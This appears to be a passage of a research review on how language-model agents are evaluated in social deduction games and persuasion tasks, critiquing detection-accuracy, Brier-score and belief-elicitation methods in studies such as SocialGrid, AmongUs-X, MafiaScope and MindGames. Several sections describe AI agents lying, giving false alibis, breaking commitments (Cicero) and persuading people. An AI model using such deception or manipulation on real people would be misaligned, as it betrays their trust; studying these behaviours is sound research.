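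In all nine combinations, groups did better when everyone could write a public statement simultaneously before voting. With 46 players and five mafia, the citizens won 70% of games with these statements and 29% without them. They would have won about 44% if eliminations had been random.

In silent games, citizens' own votes were close to chance, so the results below chance do not mean that citizens judged others worse than someone guessing at random. The mafia know each other, and they cast only 0.61% of their votes against a partner, compared with 16.1% under random voting. This shifted eliminations towards citizens. Citizens who had voted against a mafioso were also more likely to die the following night, and this pattern was strongest in silent games. Huang and Xiao did not run the experiments that would separate the effects of the mafia's votes and killings.

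The mafia could have hidden better by imitating citizens completely, as they do in Braverman, Etesami and Mossel's proof. They didn't, so once the game had exposed one mafia member, anyone that player had voted against was almost certainly a citizen, which narrowed the search for the others. Across all conditions, 88.9% of the agents' strategy notes mentioned tracking voting patterns, but groups in the silent games still did no better than chance.

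## Does a near-chance score show that the models cannot reason about behaviour?

A crewmate who votes no better than chance may have reasoned badly about what it saw, or it may have seen nothing useful. For SocialGrid, Shindo and colleagues favour the first explanation and conclude that language models "cannot accumulate behavioral evidence across turns", but their data do not establish this. The published accuracy figures range from far below chance to somewhat above it, and nobody has worked out how well a perfect reasoner would have done with the same observations.

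### What a random voter would score

A random crewmate's chance of naming an impostor depends on how many players of each kind are still alive.

| Living crewmates | Two impostors left | One impostor left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2/6 = 33% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 4 | 2/5 = 40% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 3 | 2/4 = 50% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 2 | game over | 1/2 = 50% |

Shindo and colleagues mention that chance accuracy rises to 40% and 50%, but not that it falls when the crewmates eject an impostor. Their vote counts allow a rough estimate of the average. Crewmates cast 64,184 votes and impostors 28,158, or 2.28 crewmate votes for every impostor vote. If both impostors were usually alive and the two sides skipped equally often, about 4.6 crewmates took part in an average vote. With a mix of four and five living crewmates that produces this average, random crewmates would be right about 36% of the time. This fits the claim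 that most votes took place early. An accuracy of 30% would then be clearly below chance, and 43% clearly above it.

### Five figures for overall accuracy

Both of those accuracies appear in the study, along with others.

| Where the figure comes from | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average over the 36 league pairings | 29.9% |
| Printed total for the 64,184 classified votes | 40.2% |
| The same total, recalculated from its four categories | 41.6% |
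| Comparison figure in the analysis of over-trust | 43.1% |
| Implied by the accuracy of votes with and without certain keywords | 12.6% |

The last figure, overall accuracy, can be calculated from the keyword results. The word "erratic" appeared in 67.8% of votes, and those votes were right 12.4% of the time. The other 32.2% were right 12.9% of the time, so overall accuracy is 0.678 × 12.4 + 0.322 × 12.9, or 12.6%. The same calculation with the word "kill" gives the same result. The keyword percentages also imply a total of about 20,300 votes, although Shindo and colleagues describe the counts as covering 92,342.

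The first two rows would normally differ somewhat, because one is an average over pairings and the other pools all votes, which gives more weight to pairings with more votes. But this weighting is unlikely to raise the total to 40%, because no model averaged more than 32% as a detector, and the averages varied even less between the models that played the impostors.

Alternatively, the league average may include the impostors' votes, none of which named an impostor. Counting those 28,158 votes as misses would turn 43.1% into 43.1% × 64,184 / 92,342 = 30.0%, almost exactly the published average. But SocialGrid's definition of detection accuracy excludes impostors' votes, and the match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the crewmates were right 43% of the time, and the finding of below-chance detection comes from a counting error. That error would not explain the 12.6%.

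### What the Brier score adds

The trust scores are a second source of evidence, and here the models did badly by any standard. Suppose a share p of the other players are impostors, and an agent gives every one of them the probability p. It is off by 1 − p for each impostor and by p for each crewmate, so its average squared error is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p × (1 − p)

The result rises from 0.22 at the start of the game, when p is 1/3, to 0.24 after one crewmate has gone and to its maximum of 0.25 after two. At any stage of the game, stating the base rate would therefore have beaten most of the models, which scored close to 0.33.

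It is possible to see where the extra error comes from. If an agent's stated probabilities have an average of m and a variance of v, and have nothing to do with the players' real roles, its expected score is

p × (1 − p) + (m − p)² + v

The second term measures the error from being too suspicious or too trusting in general, and the third measures the error from treating players differently without good reason. For an agent that picks its scores at random between 0 and 1, the three terms are 0.222, 0.028 and 0.083, which add up to 0.33.

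However, an agent that can partly identify the impostors can also score 0.33 if it is overconfident. Suppose a crewmate is always certain that two players are the impostors, and is always right about exactly one of them. It is wrong about two of the six players by the maximum amount, so its Brier score is 2/6, or 0.33. Yet if it votes for one of its two suspects at random, it will be right half the time. A poor Brier score shows that an agent's stated probabilities are unreliable, but not that the agent cannot tell impostors from crewmates.

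A ranking measure would separate the two problems by counting how often an agent trusts a randomly chosen crewmate more than a randomly chosen impostor, with 50% meaning that it cannot tell them apart. Shindo and colleagues report that crewmates gave impostors an average trust score of 0.532, which implies a 0.468 probability of being an impostor, well above the base rate of 0.33. If crewmates trusted one another more than this on average, they had detected a real difference rather than being equally suspicious of everyone.

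### What the agents had to go on

A model can accumulate evidence only if the program around it passes the evidence on. The five-step history in SocialGrid's published movement prompt lists only the agent's own positions and actions. If a crewmate saw a killing 100 steps before a vote, a prompt like this would contain no record of it.

The voting prompt presumably contains more than that. Shindo and colleagues describe votes as resting on each agent's "private observation history", and the agents' explanations mention how others moved. But an agent could have invented these details, since it had been told that erratic movement was suspicious. How much of the record reaches the voter matters because a program that fails to pass on observations would produce the same votes as a model that reasons badly. Shindo and colleagues list agents with better memory as future work.

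The suggested cues may have misled the voters. The movement instructions tell crewmates to treat nearby players as potential threats, so a harmless crewmate who meets someone may turn back abruptly and look erratic. A crewmate working on a long task stands in one place for 13 actions. In the keyword counts, votes that mentioned a stationary player were right 8.5% of the time, compared with 13.3% for other votes. Repeating the experiment without the suggested cues would show whether the models rely on these signs without being prompted.

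The voting instructions also list false accusations as suspicious, which is odd in a game without messages, and the action for pressing the emergency button is called "call discussion". These are probably remnants of a version with talk, as are the statements of defence that the appendix mentions. The released code should show whether any agent received another's statement. If one did, the game was not silent, and its scores would partly reflect how the models handled accusations.

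Finally, the limits on reasoning may have lowered the models' scores. Rahimirad and colleagues found that the largest reasoning models played Avalon well, but only when they reasoned extensively before each answer, and that smaller models distilled from them (trained to imitate their output) performed much worse. SocialGrid's 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 is a distilled model, and it ran with extended reasoning switched off. The "reasoning" version of Phi-4 may also have been the ordinary one, judging by the download tag in the study's list of models. The finding that detection did not improve with scale therefore applies to models of 14 to 120 billion parameters that answered almost immediately.

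### Too little evidence or poor use of it

Even a perfect reasoner scores close to chance when most voters have seen nothing useful. Suppose that a share w of votes come from crewmates with conclusive evidence, and that the rest can only guess, with a chance c of being right. The highest possible accuracy is then

w + (1 − w) × c

In SocialGrid, 12.5% of explanations fell into the strong-evidence category. With c at 36%, the ceiling would be 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.36, or 44%, barely above the crewmates' pooled 40% to 43%. If only the 1.7% of votes that mentioned a killing had conclusive evidence, the ceiling would be 37%.

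The true ceiling is probably higher than either figure, because an observer can combine many pieces of weak evidence, and crewmates may have seen revealing things that they failed to mention. The ceiling could be calculated with an ideal observer given each crewmate's exact observations, but SocialGrid includes neither an ideal observer nor human players for comparison.

Researchers can compare models with people without having the two play each other. *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on recorded games in which the human players had noted their beliefs about one another as they played. The models' results can therefore be compared with how often people worked out who Merlin was from the same kind of information.

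The experiment with larger maps does not help decide between the two explanations. Accuracy was already close to chance on the smallest map, so making the evidence scarcer could not lower it much further. A test in one small room where everyone can see everyone else would have been more informative.

Votes that cite a killing are the best available evidence on this question. According to keyword counts, they were right 53.3% of the time, compared with 11.9% for votes that did not mention one. The models therefore responded to the most important kind of evidence, so they are probably not completely unable to reason about behaviour. But a crewmate who has seen a murder should be right nearly every time, and almost half of the votes that cited a killing were wrong.

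Blaming the models for that would require knowing what the voters had seen. A search for the word "kill" also finds explanations that nobody has been killed yet, or that a player might be planning to kill. The category of strong evidence also includes "saw", which fits a crewmate who saw somebody working on a task, and "vent", the name of the shortcuts that impostors use in Among Us. None of the 14 actions in SocialGrid involves a vent, so some models may have imagined that they were playing the original game, or the search may have matched words such as "prevent".

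Someone could answer the question by searching the logs for every killing that took place within a crewmate's view and checking how that crewmate voted. There should be many such cases, because the impostors are told that nobody more than two tiles away can witness a killing, but agents can see four tiles in each direction. If those crewmates mostly voted for the killer, the low average reflects a shortage of evidence, but if they voted for somebody else, the problem lies in the models or their memory.

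### Tests in which everyone sees the same evidence

In a simpler design, the researcher gives the model the record of a finished game and asks what is going on. Because the model isn't playing, it cannot miss something by being in the wrong room or lose by playing badly.

In *Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025), a language model watches two programs play repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors and tries to identify their strategies from a list of 19. Three strategies always play the same move, 13 choose at random with fixed probabilities, and three react to earlier rounds, for instance by copying the opponent's last move. The model also predicts how often each player will win, draw or lose. Because the researchers chose the strategies, they can calculate the correct frequencies and compare the predictions with them.

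Suppose the first player always plays rock and the second plays rock or scissors with equal probability. The first player then wins half the rounds and draws the other half. A model that predicts one-third each for a win, a draw and a loss gets a Brier score of (1/6)² + (1/6)² + (1/3)², or 0.17, while a perfect prediction gets 0. (This version adds up the errors for the three outcomes, so its values are not comparable with SocialGrid's.)

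A model can predict outcomes correctly without recognising the players' strategies. Against an opponent who picks all three moves with equal probability, every strategy wins, draws and loses a third of the time each, so a model could completely misread the first player and still get a perfect score. Wang and Liu therefore also count how often the model names the right strategies. Their design solves the problem of missing evidence, but it cannot show how a model copes with pretence, because the players have no reason to disguise their strategies.

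Fixed records of hidden-role games come closer to what SocialGrid is meant to measure. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), models read public transcripts of Avalon games and infer which side each player is on. Qwen2.5-7B, half the size of the smallest model in the SocialGrid league, improved from about 55% accuracy early in training to about 78% late in training.

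In a five-player game, a model that called everyone loyal would be right about three of the five players, or 60%, so a score of 55% is worse than that. The later score of 78% is well above 60%, which makes it unlikely that models of this size are unable to infer hidden roles. But public transcripts can include discussion as well as votes, so the improvement may partly reflect better interpretation of what players say.

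*SocialMaze* (2025) tests social reasoning with six tasks, including one called Hidden Role Deduction. Models with stronger chain-of-thought reasoning, in which they write out intermediate steps, did better on the tasks that required deeper inference. This is another reason to doubt that the nearly instant answers in SocialGrid show the limit of what its models could do.

### When rule errors decide the game

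Playing a game also introduces errors unrelated to reading other players. The clearest evidence comes from *MINDGAMES* (2026), which reports on a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference and is separate from the persuasion task called MindGames. In the competition, 76 teams submitted 944 agents, which played 29,571 matches. One of the four games was Secret Mafia, a six-player version of Mafia with discussion.

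Agents often broke the rules, for instance by making invalid moves. These errors could lose them the game, so their opponents benefited without playing skilfully. In Secret Mafia, a few very error-prone agents distorted the results so much that the ranking may have rewarded surviving other agents' mistakes as much as skill. The rankings for a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma and for Colonel Blotto, a two-player game about distributing troops, were much easier to interpret.

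The number of players is one likely reason for a near-chance score. If every agent has a 10% chance of making a serious error during a game, errors will affect 19% of games with two players and 47% of games with six. A perceptive villager can lose because another villager submits an invalid vote at a critical moment.

The competition's organisers responded by assembling a fixed set of strong opponents that rarely make errors. A new agent plays all roles equally often against this set, and the results show which player caused each error. SocialGrid already guards against malformed answers by forcing the models to reply in a fixed format. But its win rates have a similar weakness, since crewmates lost many games by failing to finish their tasks in time. Detection accuracy is therefore a better measure, provided the researchers count the votes correctly.

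### What a sound silent test needs

The most important addition to a game like SocialGrid would be a complete record of what each voter could see before each vote. The researchers could give this record to a language model and a person, and use it to calculate what an ideal observer would believe about each player's role. If the ideal observer names an impostor 45% of the time and the model does so 40% of the time, the game contains little evidence and the model has used most of it. If the ideal observer reaches 90%, a score of 40% is a serious failure by the model.

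An ideal observer needs a model of how players in each role behave. This is hard to obtain for humans but easier for language models, because researchers can put the same agent in the same situation many times as a crewmate and many times as an impostor, and count what it does. SocialGrid's agents always chose their most probable answer, so such a test would have to let their answers vary or count their actions across many similar situations.

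The test should also vary how obvious the evidence is. Some records would show a killing in plain view, while in others only a pattern over hundreds of steps would give the impostor away, such as a player visiting many tasks and never completing one. A model that fails on the first kind has a basic problem with reading behaviour. If it fails only on the second, it may lack memory, which researchers can check by supplying the full record at the time of the vote. The voting instructions should explain the rules without suggesting what suspicious behaviour looks like, and the models should be able to reason at length.

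Each vote should be scored against its own chance level, calculated from the number of crewmates and impostors still alive. Brier scores should be compared with the base-rate score of p × (1 − p) and reported with a measure of whether the agent ranks impostors below crewmates. Uncertainty estimates should treat the game as the unit, because crewmates who vote in the same game often react to the same events. As a result, 64,000 votes from around a thousand games contain far less information than 64,000 independent votes would.

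## When players can talk, how is reading others told apart from influencing them?

When players can talk, the win rate mixes skill at reading others with skill at swaying them, as in Mini-Mafia, and some wins require neither. Mirakhor (2026) points out in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* that an impostor in Among Us can win without deceiving anyone by hiding until time runs out, and that a crewmate who has detected nothing can win if an arbitrary vote happens to hit the impostor. The role can also matter more than the player, which a single rating per model cannot represent. Mirakhor had 37 pairs of models play each other in both roles, and in 26 of them the crew side won more often whichever model was playing it.

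### Removing or rearranging the talk

O'Gara (2023) made an early attempt to separate the two skills with the game *Hoodwinked*. The players are locked in a four-room house and search for a key, while one of them tries to kill the others. After a murder, each survivor makes a statement, and then they all vote on whom to banish. Anyone who was in the room during the murder knows who did it.

O'Gara tested four OpenAI models as killers against each of the same four as innocent players. The more advanced of two killers was less likely to be banished in 18 of 24 comparisons. On average, the banishment rate was 36% for the more advanced killer and 51% for the less advanced one. O'Gara attributed this gap to persuasion, having found little difference in the killers' actions. More advanced killers committed about as many murders per game as less advanced ones (1.40 against 1.38), and about the same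 share of their murders had a witness (20% against 21%). But players who had not seen the murder were less likely to vote for the more advanced killer in 19 of 24 comparisons.

This argument works by elimination but leaves some possibilities open. More advanced killers usually waited longer before their first murder, and more innocent players escaped from them. Both differences could have affected what the remaining voters knew. O'Gara did not ask voters what they believed before the discussion. The silent games tested how discussion affected voters but did not compare more and less advanced killers. If such a comparison had shown that more advanced killers lost their advantage in silent games, the case for persuasion would be much stronger.

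The advantage also did not grow steadily with capability. In O'Gara's banishment rates, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than the two GPT-3 models in all 16 comparisons. But when GPT-4 was compared with GPT-3.5, and the two GPT-3 models with each other, the more advanced model did better in only two of eight comparisons. The GPT-3 models could read less text at once, so the program sometimes cut early turns from their prompts. Even a persuasive killer will struggle to give a consistent alibi without a record of where it went.

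The games without discussion provide better evidence of influence. When GPT-3 Curie played, the group banished the killer in 33% of games without discussion and 55% with it. But witnesses already knew who the killer was, so discussion could do little except mislead them, and their rate of correct votes fell from 82% without discussion to 70% with it. GPT-3.5's witnesses always voted correctly, with or without discussion.

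The order of speaking also matters. Huang and Xiao, whose silent groups never beat chance at Mafia, compared simultaneous statements with speaking in turn, where later speakers hear earlier ones. Lopsided votes were equally common in both cases. Those votes targeted mafia members at 2.53 times the chance rate after simultaneous statements, but at only 1.08 times after speaking in turn. Agreement among voters is therefore poor evidence that they have inferred anyone's role correctly.

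Some of the benefit of simultaneous statements came from a verbal giveaway. In their first games, 91% of citizens announced their role but only 30% of the mafia did, and first-day votes identified mafia members at three times the chance rate. Within two generations of rewritten strategy notes, citizens had stopped making the announcement and the cue had faded. Comparing games with and without talk shows how much talking helps a group, but that benefit includes the effect of giveaways like this one.

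### Asking for beliefs before and after a discussion

A more direct method is to ask agents privately what they believe. Mirakhor's benchmark, AmongUs-X, does this in a text version of Among Us, with 21 models from seven families and 8,718 games. At every meeting, the program questions each living player before anyone speaks and again after three rounds of discussion, just before the vote. The player estimates how likely each of the others is to be an impostor and how likely it is to vote for each of them. Mirakhor calculates eight measures from these answers and the game's records.

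| Measure | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| Detection | One minus the Brier score of a player's beliefs about who is an impostor |
| Deceptive efficacy | Average fall in crewmates' suspicion of an impostor during a discussion |
| Social influence | How far the other players' average voting intentions move during a discussion, from 0 to 1 |
| Belief volatility | How far one player's own suspicions move during a discussion, from 0 to 1 |
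| Consensus within a side | 1 if the whole side intends to vote for the same player, 0 if its votes are spread evenly |
| Alibi grounding | Rooms a player both claimed and visited, as a share of all rooms it claimed or visited |
| Zero-shot coordination | Geometric mean of how widely teammates spread over the map and how much the rooms they claim overlap |
| Objective viability | Harmonic mean of progress (the share of tasks done or crewmates killed) and the share of the game survived |

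Deceptive efficacy is the measure that concerns influence most directly:

deceptive efficacy = average of (suspicion before − suspicion after)

If two crewmates give an impostor probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 before a discussion and 0.2 and 0.4 after it, the impostor scores +0.1. If a witness speaks up and the probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.8 instead, the impostor scores −0.3.

Mirakhor then checked which of these skills a rating based on wins would reflect. Each model's rating in a role was the logarithm of its odds of winning in that role. Across the 20 models that played against other models, the crewmate rating correlated at 0.81 with detection and 0.83 with consensus. The impostor rating correlated at only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.42). Two more sophisticated rating systems, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill, gave correlations of 0.19 and 0.17.

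The two sides win in different ways, which helps explain this. Crewmates mostly win by voting out the impostors, so they need to identify them. Impostors can win by killing quickly or running out the clock, without changing anyone's mind. The impostors' rating correlated better with objective viability, at 0.47. That correlation is partly built in, because an impostor that kills and survives is close to winning by definition. The number of impostors also matters. When models played copies of themselves, crewmates won 92% to 94% of games with one impostor, but 46% and 65% in the two set-ups with two.

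Successful deception may also have been too rare for a rating to track. In the games between copies, all 21 models had negative deceptive efficacy, from −0.167 to −0.005, so crewmates typically suspected impostors more after a discussion than before it. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, similarly found that impostors in 1,100 games of Among Us mostly equivocated instead of lying outright, and that this rarely helped them win.

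An impostor can persuade people and still get a negative score, because witnesses speak in the same discussion. If suspicion would have risen by 0.3 had the impostor said nothing, and its denial limited the rise to 0.1, the impostor scores −0.1. The social influence measure has a related weakness, because a speaker's score depends on how far everyone else's voting intentions moved, regardless of who moved them.

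AmongUs-X also interferes with the discussion. The program checks claims about location against its records and can add "LIE DETECTED" or "CONFIRMED" to the text other players read. It also gives impostors a menu of lies and, after a kill, a false alibi that places them in a room not next to the scene. So the program may supply a lie to one player and expose it to the others. Agents' beliefs after a discussion partly reflect how they respond to these hints.

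The beliefs that agents state before the first discussion avoid this problem because they are based only on actions, much as in SocialGrid, although the players will talk later. By the second meeting, agents remember what others said in the first, so their beliefs are no longer based only on actions.

Mirakhor's description of detection as solved is doubtful, because the models did only modestly better than the base rate with one impostor and about the same with two. In the two set-ups with one impostor, the models averaged 0.87 and 0.88 on detection. With everyone still alive, a crewmate who gave each of the others the base-rate probability of being an impostor would score 0.81 and 0.84. With two impostors, the models averaged 0.75 and 0.78, and the same crewmate would score 0.76 and 0.78. The exact benchmark depends on how many players had died before each meeting.

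Mirakhor also reports that the stated probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that, for example, players rated 70% likely to be impostors are impostors about 70% of the time. But only 2% to 6% of the players judged in that sample were impostors, while in these games impostors always make up at least 20% of the other players a crewmate faces. An agent that called nearly everyone innocent would look well calibrated in such a sample.

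### Following beliefs from one message to the next

With only two rounds of questions per meeting, it is hard to tell which remark changed an agent's mind. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) questions every living agent after each public message in seven-player games of Mafia. It puts the questions to a copy of the agent's conversation, so neither the questions nor the answers enter the game. In a randomised comparison, the mafia won 84 of 120 games with this questioning and 89 of 120 without it. These results show no sign that the questioning interfered with the games, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

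In the main batch of 30 games, played by a DeepSeek model, agents outside the mafia named a top suspect just before voting and then voted for that suspect in 176 of 204 cases (86%). Random choice would have matched 23.5% of the time. Votes matched suspicions in 28 of 47 cases in another batch of DeepSeek games and in 452 of 456 with GPT-4o-mini. In the main batch and the GPT-4o-mini games, then, a bad vote usually followed from a bad suspicion rather than a failure to act on a good one. Even when agents in the main batch were at least 80% confident about someone's role, they were right only 61% of the time. Agents in the main batch also overestimated how much others suspected them, predicting suspicion 2.6 times as often as others reported it.

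When a player votes for the person they suspect, the match does not show where the suspicion came from. In one game, two mafia members, Logan and Finley, criticised how a player called Gray had interpreted the first night. Gray was the top suspect of two of the six living players before Logan spoke, and of five after Finley spoke. Two players' votes also contradicted their own guesses about roles, which the votes alone would not have shown. Bailey, one of those who had switched to suspecting Gray, later voted for Gray but, when asked separately, still called Gray a villager with 75% confidence. Gray correctly labelled Logan as mafia and called Bailey a villager, then voted for Bailey.

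Some shifts in belief are noise. When Karpov and colleagues asked for the top suspect five times at each of nine saved moments, 42 of the 90 pairs of answers from the same moment disagreed. All the disagreements came from introductions and night phases, and none from the three moments during discussion or voting. A change of suspect during discussion or voting is thus better evidence of influence than one during introductions, though this comparison relies on only three discussion or voting moments.

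*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) ties belief changes to single messages in a different way. For each of 1,224 accusations from 200 finished games of Werewolf, a model is given what a surviving village-side player knew at that point and rates both the accuser and the accused. It then reads the accusation and reports how far each rating has moved. Because only the message is added, this is a cleaner measure of influence than a whole discussion. However, the model sees its earlier ratings and is asked directly for the shift, so it may report how far an accusation should move them rather than how far it did.

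Recorded beliefs may not explain the results. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), a separate program tracked role beliefs for the agents. Across 1,080 games, the good side won more often when agents received these beliefs, but the agents seldom acted directly on them. The extra wins may therefore have come from something other than better inference.

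Even when nobody talks, a player can win with inaccurate beliefs about its opponent. In *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026), models played a version of chess in which each side can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another and wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated where it thought the opponent's royal piece was. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured a piece that it considered more than 50% likely to be royal, the piece was royal in 1 of 62 cases. The sample is skewed because pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be royal, but a player with beliefs this poor could still win.

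### Checking votes and statements against a standard

Another approach compares a model's votes with those of skilled people. In the board game Secret Hitler, a liberal majority plays against a fascist minority that coordinates in secret. Each round, the players vote on a government, which then privately chooses a policy to enact. Bauer studied the game in a master's thesis, *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust* (2025), which became *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (2026). Rule-based agents agreed with expert human votes 86.7% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, agreed 59.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

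Agreement with experts depends less on persuasive skill than winning does, because the voter does not have to convince anyone. But experts can misjudge roles or vote for tactical reasons, and the rule-based agents reproduced most expert votes without considering anyone's beliefs or aims. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of theory of mind, though Llama's low score is still evidence that it voted poorly. Bauer measured role identification and sustained deception separately. Models playing fascists often revealed hidden information, and their games were about 40% shorter than human games. Asking the models to reason step by step or giving them a memory did not help.

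In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried to measure deception and its detection statement by statement. After each statement in a game of Werewolf, the speaker privately labels it honest or deceptive, and the other players judge it without seeing that label. According to the study's summary, werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of turns. Of the statements that listeners flagged as deceptive, 71% to 73% were deceptive by the speaker's label, and listeners' overall accuracy was 52%.

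The detailed results do not match this summary. They cover 324 statements instead of 7,320, and werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive, or 76%. Villagers, who have no role to hide, labelled 107 of their 150 deceptive, or 71%. Either the agents counted ordinary caution as deception or they misunderstood the question. Across all roles, speakers labelled about 70% of statements deceptive, so random flags from listeners would also have been right about 70% of the time. Listeners' overall accuracy was 52%, lower than the roughly 70% they would have reached by flagging every statement.

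Even with reliable labels, WOLF would not measure how well listeners infer roles. Listeners flagged the Seer and the Doctor, both on the village side, about as often as they flagged the werewolves. The Seer and the Doctor have good reasons to withhold information, so a listener could correctly notice that they were holding something back and still misjudge which side they were on.

### A player who wants to look guilty

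In ordinary Werewolf, a player can do well by voting for whoever looks most suspicious. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) calls this the cue-sufficiency problem and adds a Jester, who wins only if the others vote them out. The ten players are six villagers, a Doctor, two werewolves and the Jester. A suspicious player may now be a werewolf, whom the villagers should remove, or the Jester, whom they should leave alone.

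In 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, the Jester won 55%, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. In half of these games, the Jester could use lessons from earlier ones. Mittal also ran a control that replaced the Jester with another villager. GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 of those games, compared with 35% of similar games with the Jester. This shows that they could win ordinary Werewolf, but not that they had considered what a suspicious player might want.

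The drop from 100% to 35% overstates the failure, however, because the Jester changes the rules as well as the cues. In the ordinary game, villagers can vote out an innocent player and recover, but voting out the Jester loses the game at once, so villagers would win less often even with the same judgement.

The werewolves' votes are more informative. Werewolves know each other, so they know that any other suspicious player is either innocent or the Jester. Yet GPT-4.1's werewolves helped to vote out the Jester on the first day in 60% to 70% of games, which made the werewolves lose immediately. A werewolf choosing at random among the players outside its team would have picked the Jester about one time in seven. The werewolves seem to have followed the general suspicion without considering who would benefit. Their votes still don't fully separate reading from influence, because the Jester attracts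 votes largely by what it says.

### Comparing plans with actions

Diplomacy is a board game with no hidden teams, but its seven players negotiate in private and can break their promises. Meta's program Cicero plays it by combining a language model with strategic planning. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied how much of Cicero's success came from communication. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games they had it play with people.

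One study of Cicero, an AI agent that plays Diplomacy, measured persuasion by recording each player's planned moves before negotiations and their final moves afterwards. It counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, and Cicero in 10.9% of its attempts. This measure can include coincidences, since a player may change plans independently and happen to choose the suggested move. Still, it connects messages to actions without relying on players' reports of their beliefs.

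Talk also made little difference when Cicero played against copies of itself. Wongkamjan and colleagues had some copies send full messages, messages about moves only, or random messages from old games, while others stayed silent. Compared with random messages, the best form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), with an uncertainty interval that included zero, whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

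Cicero is therefore a plausible case of strong play with weak persuasion, but its low success rate may partly reflect distrust. The human players knew a bot was in the game and became good at identifying it. They judged 14.4% of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from humans, although Cicero broke its detected commitments less often than people did. The same suggestions might have persuaded more people had they come from a human. Cicero's wins also don't show that it read people well, since better tactics could explain them.

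### Which method isolates behavioural inference best

When players can talk, the best available approach is to ask agents privately for their beliefs before anyone has spoken, and score those beliefs against the true roles. AmongUs-X asks at this point, and MafiaScope asks its questions in copies of the conversation so that they don't affect play. Combining the two would measure inference from actions without removing the later discussion. As in a silent test, the scores would need to be compared with the base rate and an ideal observer.

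This would still measure what agents report, which may differ from what drives their actions. Joshi's captures and Gray's vote show why studies should record both reports and actions. Agents may also act differently than they would in a silent game, because an impostor who expects a discussion can choose its movements to support a later alibi. Results from the opening minutes of a talking game therefore might not apply to agents that never talk.

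Measuring influence requires a different experiment, in which the same listener with the same history either receives a message or does not. Karpov and colleagues came close by replaying saved moments with a different statement from one player. But the new statement could also change that player's vote, and they ran each version only once. Repeating each version many times, with the speaker's vote held fixed, would show how much the words alone influenced the other players.

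## Can a model persuade people without working out what they think?

A persuader can either find out what listeners know and want and choose what to tell them accordingly, or use arguments that work on most people. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two by having OpenAI's o3 persuade both people and a simple program that responded only to relevant facts. With people, o3 scored at least as high as human persuaders while asking few questions. With the program, it nearly always failed when it had to find out for itself what the program knew and valued.

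Moore and colleagues wanted to measure planning theory of mind, the ability to use a model of another agent's mind to choose interventions that change what that agent believes or does. The idea comes from *Planning with Theory of Mind* (2022), in which Ho, Saxe and Cushman argue that researchers have paid too much attention to predicting behaviour and too little to changing it.

In their example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck that he believes is in the north lot, but the truck has moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north just by knowing that he returns to where he last saw the truck. To get him to the truck, she needs to know what would change his belief. Suppose Harold uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot. If Grace saw him use that door, she could predict that he would go south, but urging him to use it would not help,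 because he would walk out and turn north. Suggesting that he look out of the south window would work, because he would see the truck.

People can also influence each other by habit. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, she may use it more often without considering what he thinks. Successful influence is therefore weak evidence of planning theory of mind unless familiar methods fail in that situation.

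### How MindGames works

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a persuasion task called MindGames. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals on a topic such as AI policy or school lunches. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on each of three attributes, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose one particular proposal.

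The target knows only five of the facts. It also has its own values, so it likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute. It scores each proposal by adding 1 for every known effect it welcomes and subtracting 1 for every unwelcome one, then chooses the proposal with the highest total.

In the following game, the target likes all three attributes and the persuader wants it to choose A. The four facts that the target doesn't know come from an example in the 2026 study, and the other five are illustrative.

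| Proposal | Safety and control of AI | Development speed | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | increases | increases (unknown to target) | decreases |
| B | no effect | increases (unknown to target) | increases (unknown to target) |
| C | decreases (unknown to target) | increases | no effect |

The target's choice depends on what it learns.

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
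| The five facts it starts with | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A increases speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that C decreases safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All nine facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Revealing only the good news about A produces a tie, and in a tie the target keeps its earlier choice, so the persuader also has to reveal the bad news about C. Revealing everything fails because the target then learns that B suits it best. Moore and colleagues generated all their games to have this structure, so neither praising one proposal nor listing every fact can win.

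The right facts to reveal depend on the target. If the target disliked development speed, revealing that A increases it would count against A. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader sees what the target knows and values, and a single well-chosen message can win. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to ask the target for this information. Each persuader has eight messages of up to 300 characters, and human persuaders earned a $1 bonus for every success.

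Someone who reveals facts at random seldom wins. If they make n random draws from the nine facts, with repeats allowed, their chance of success is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

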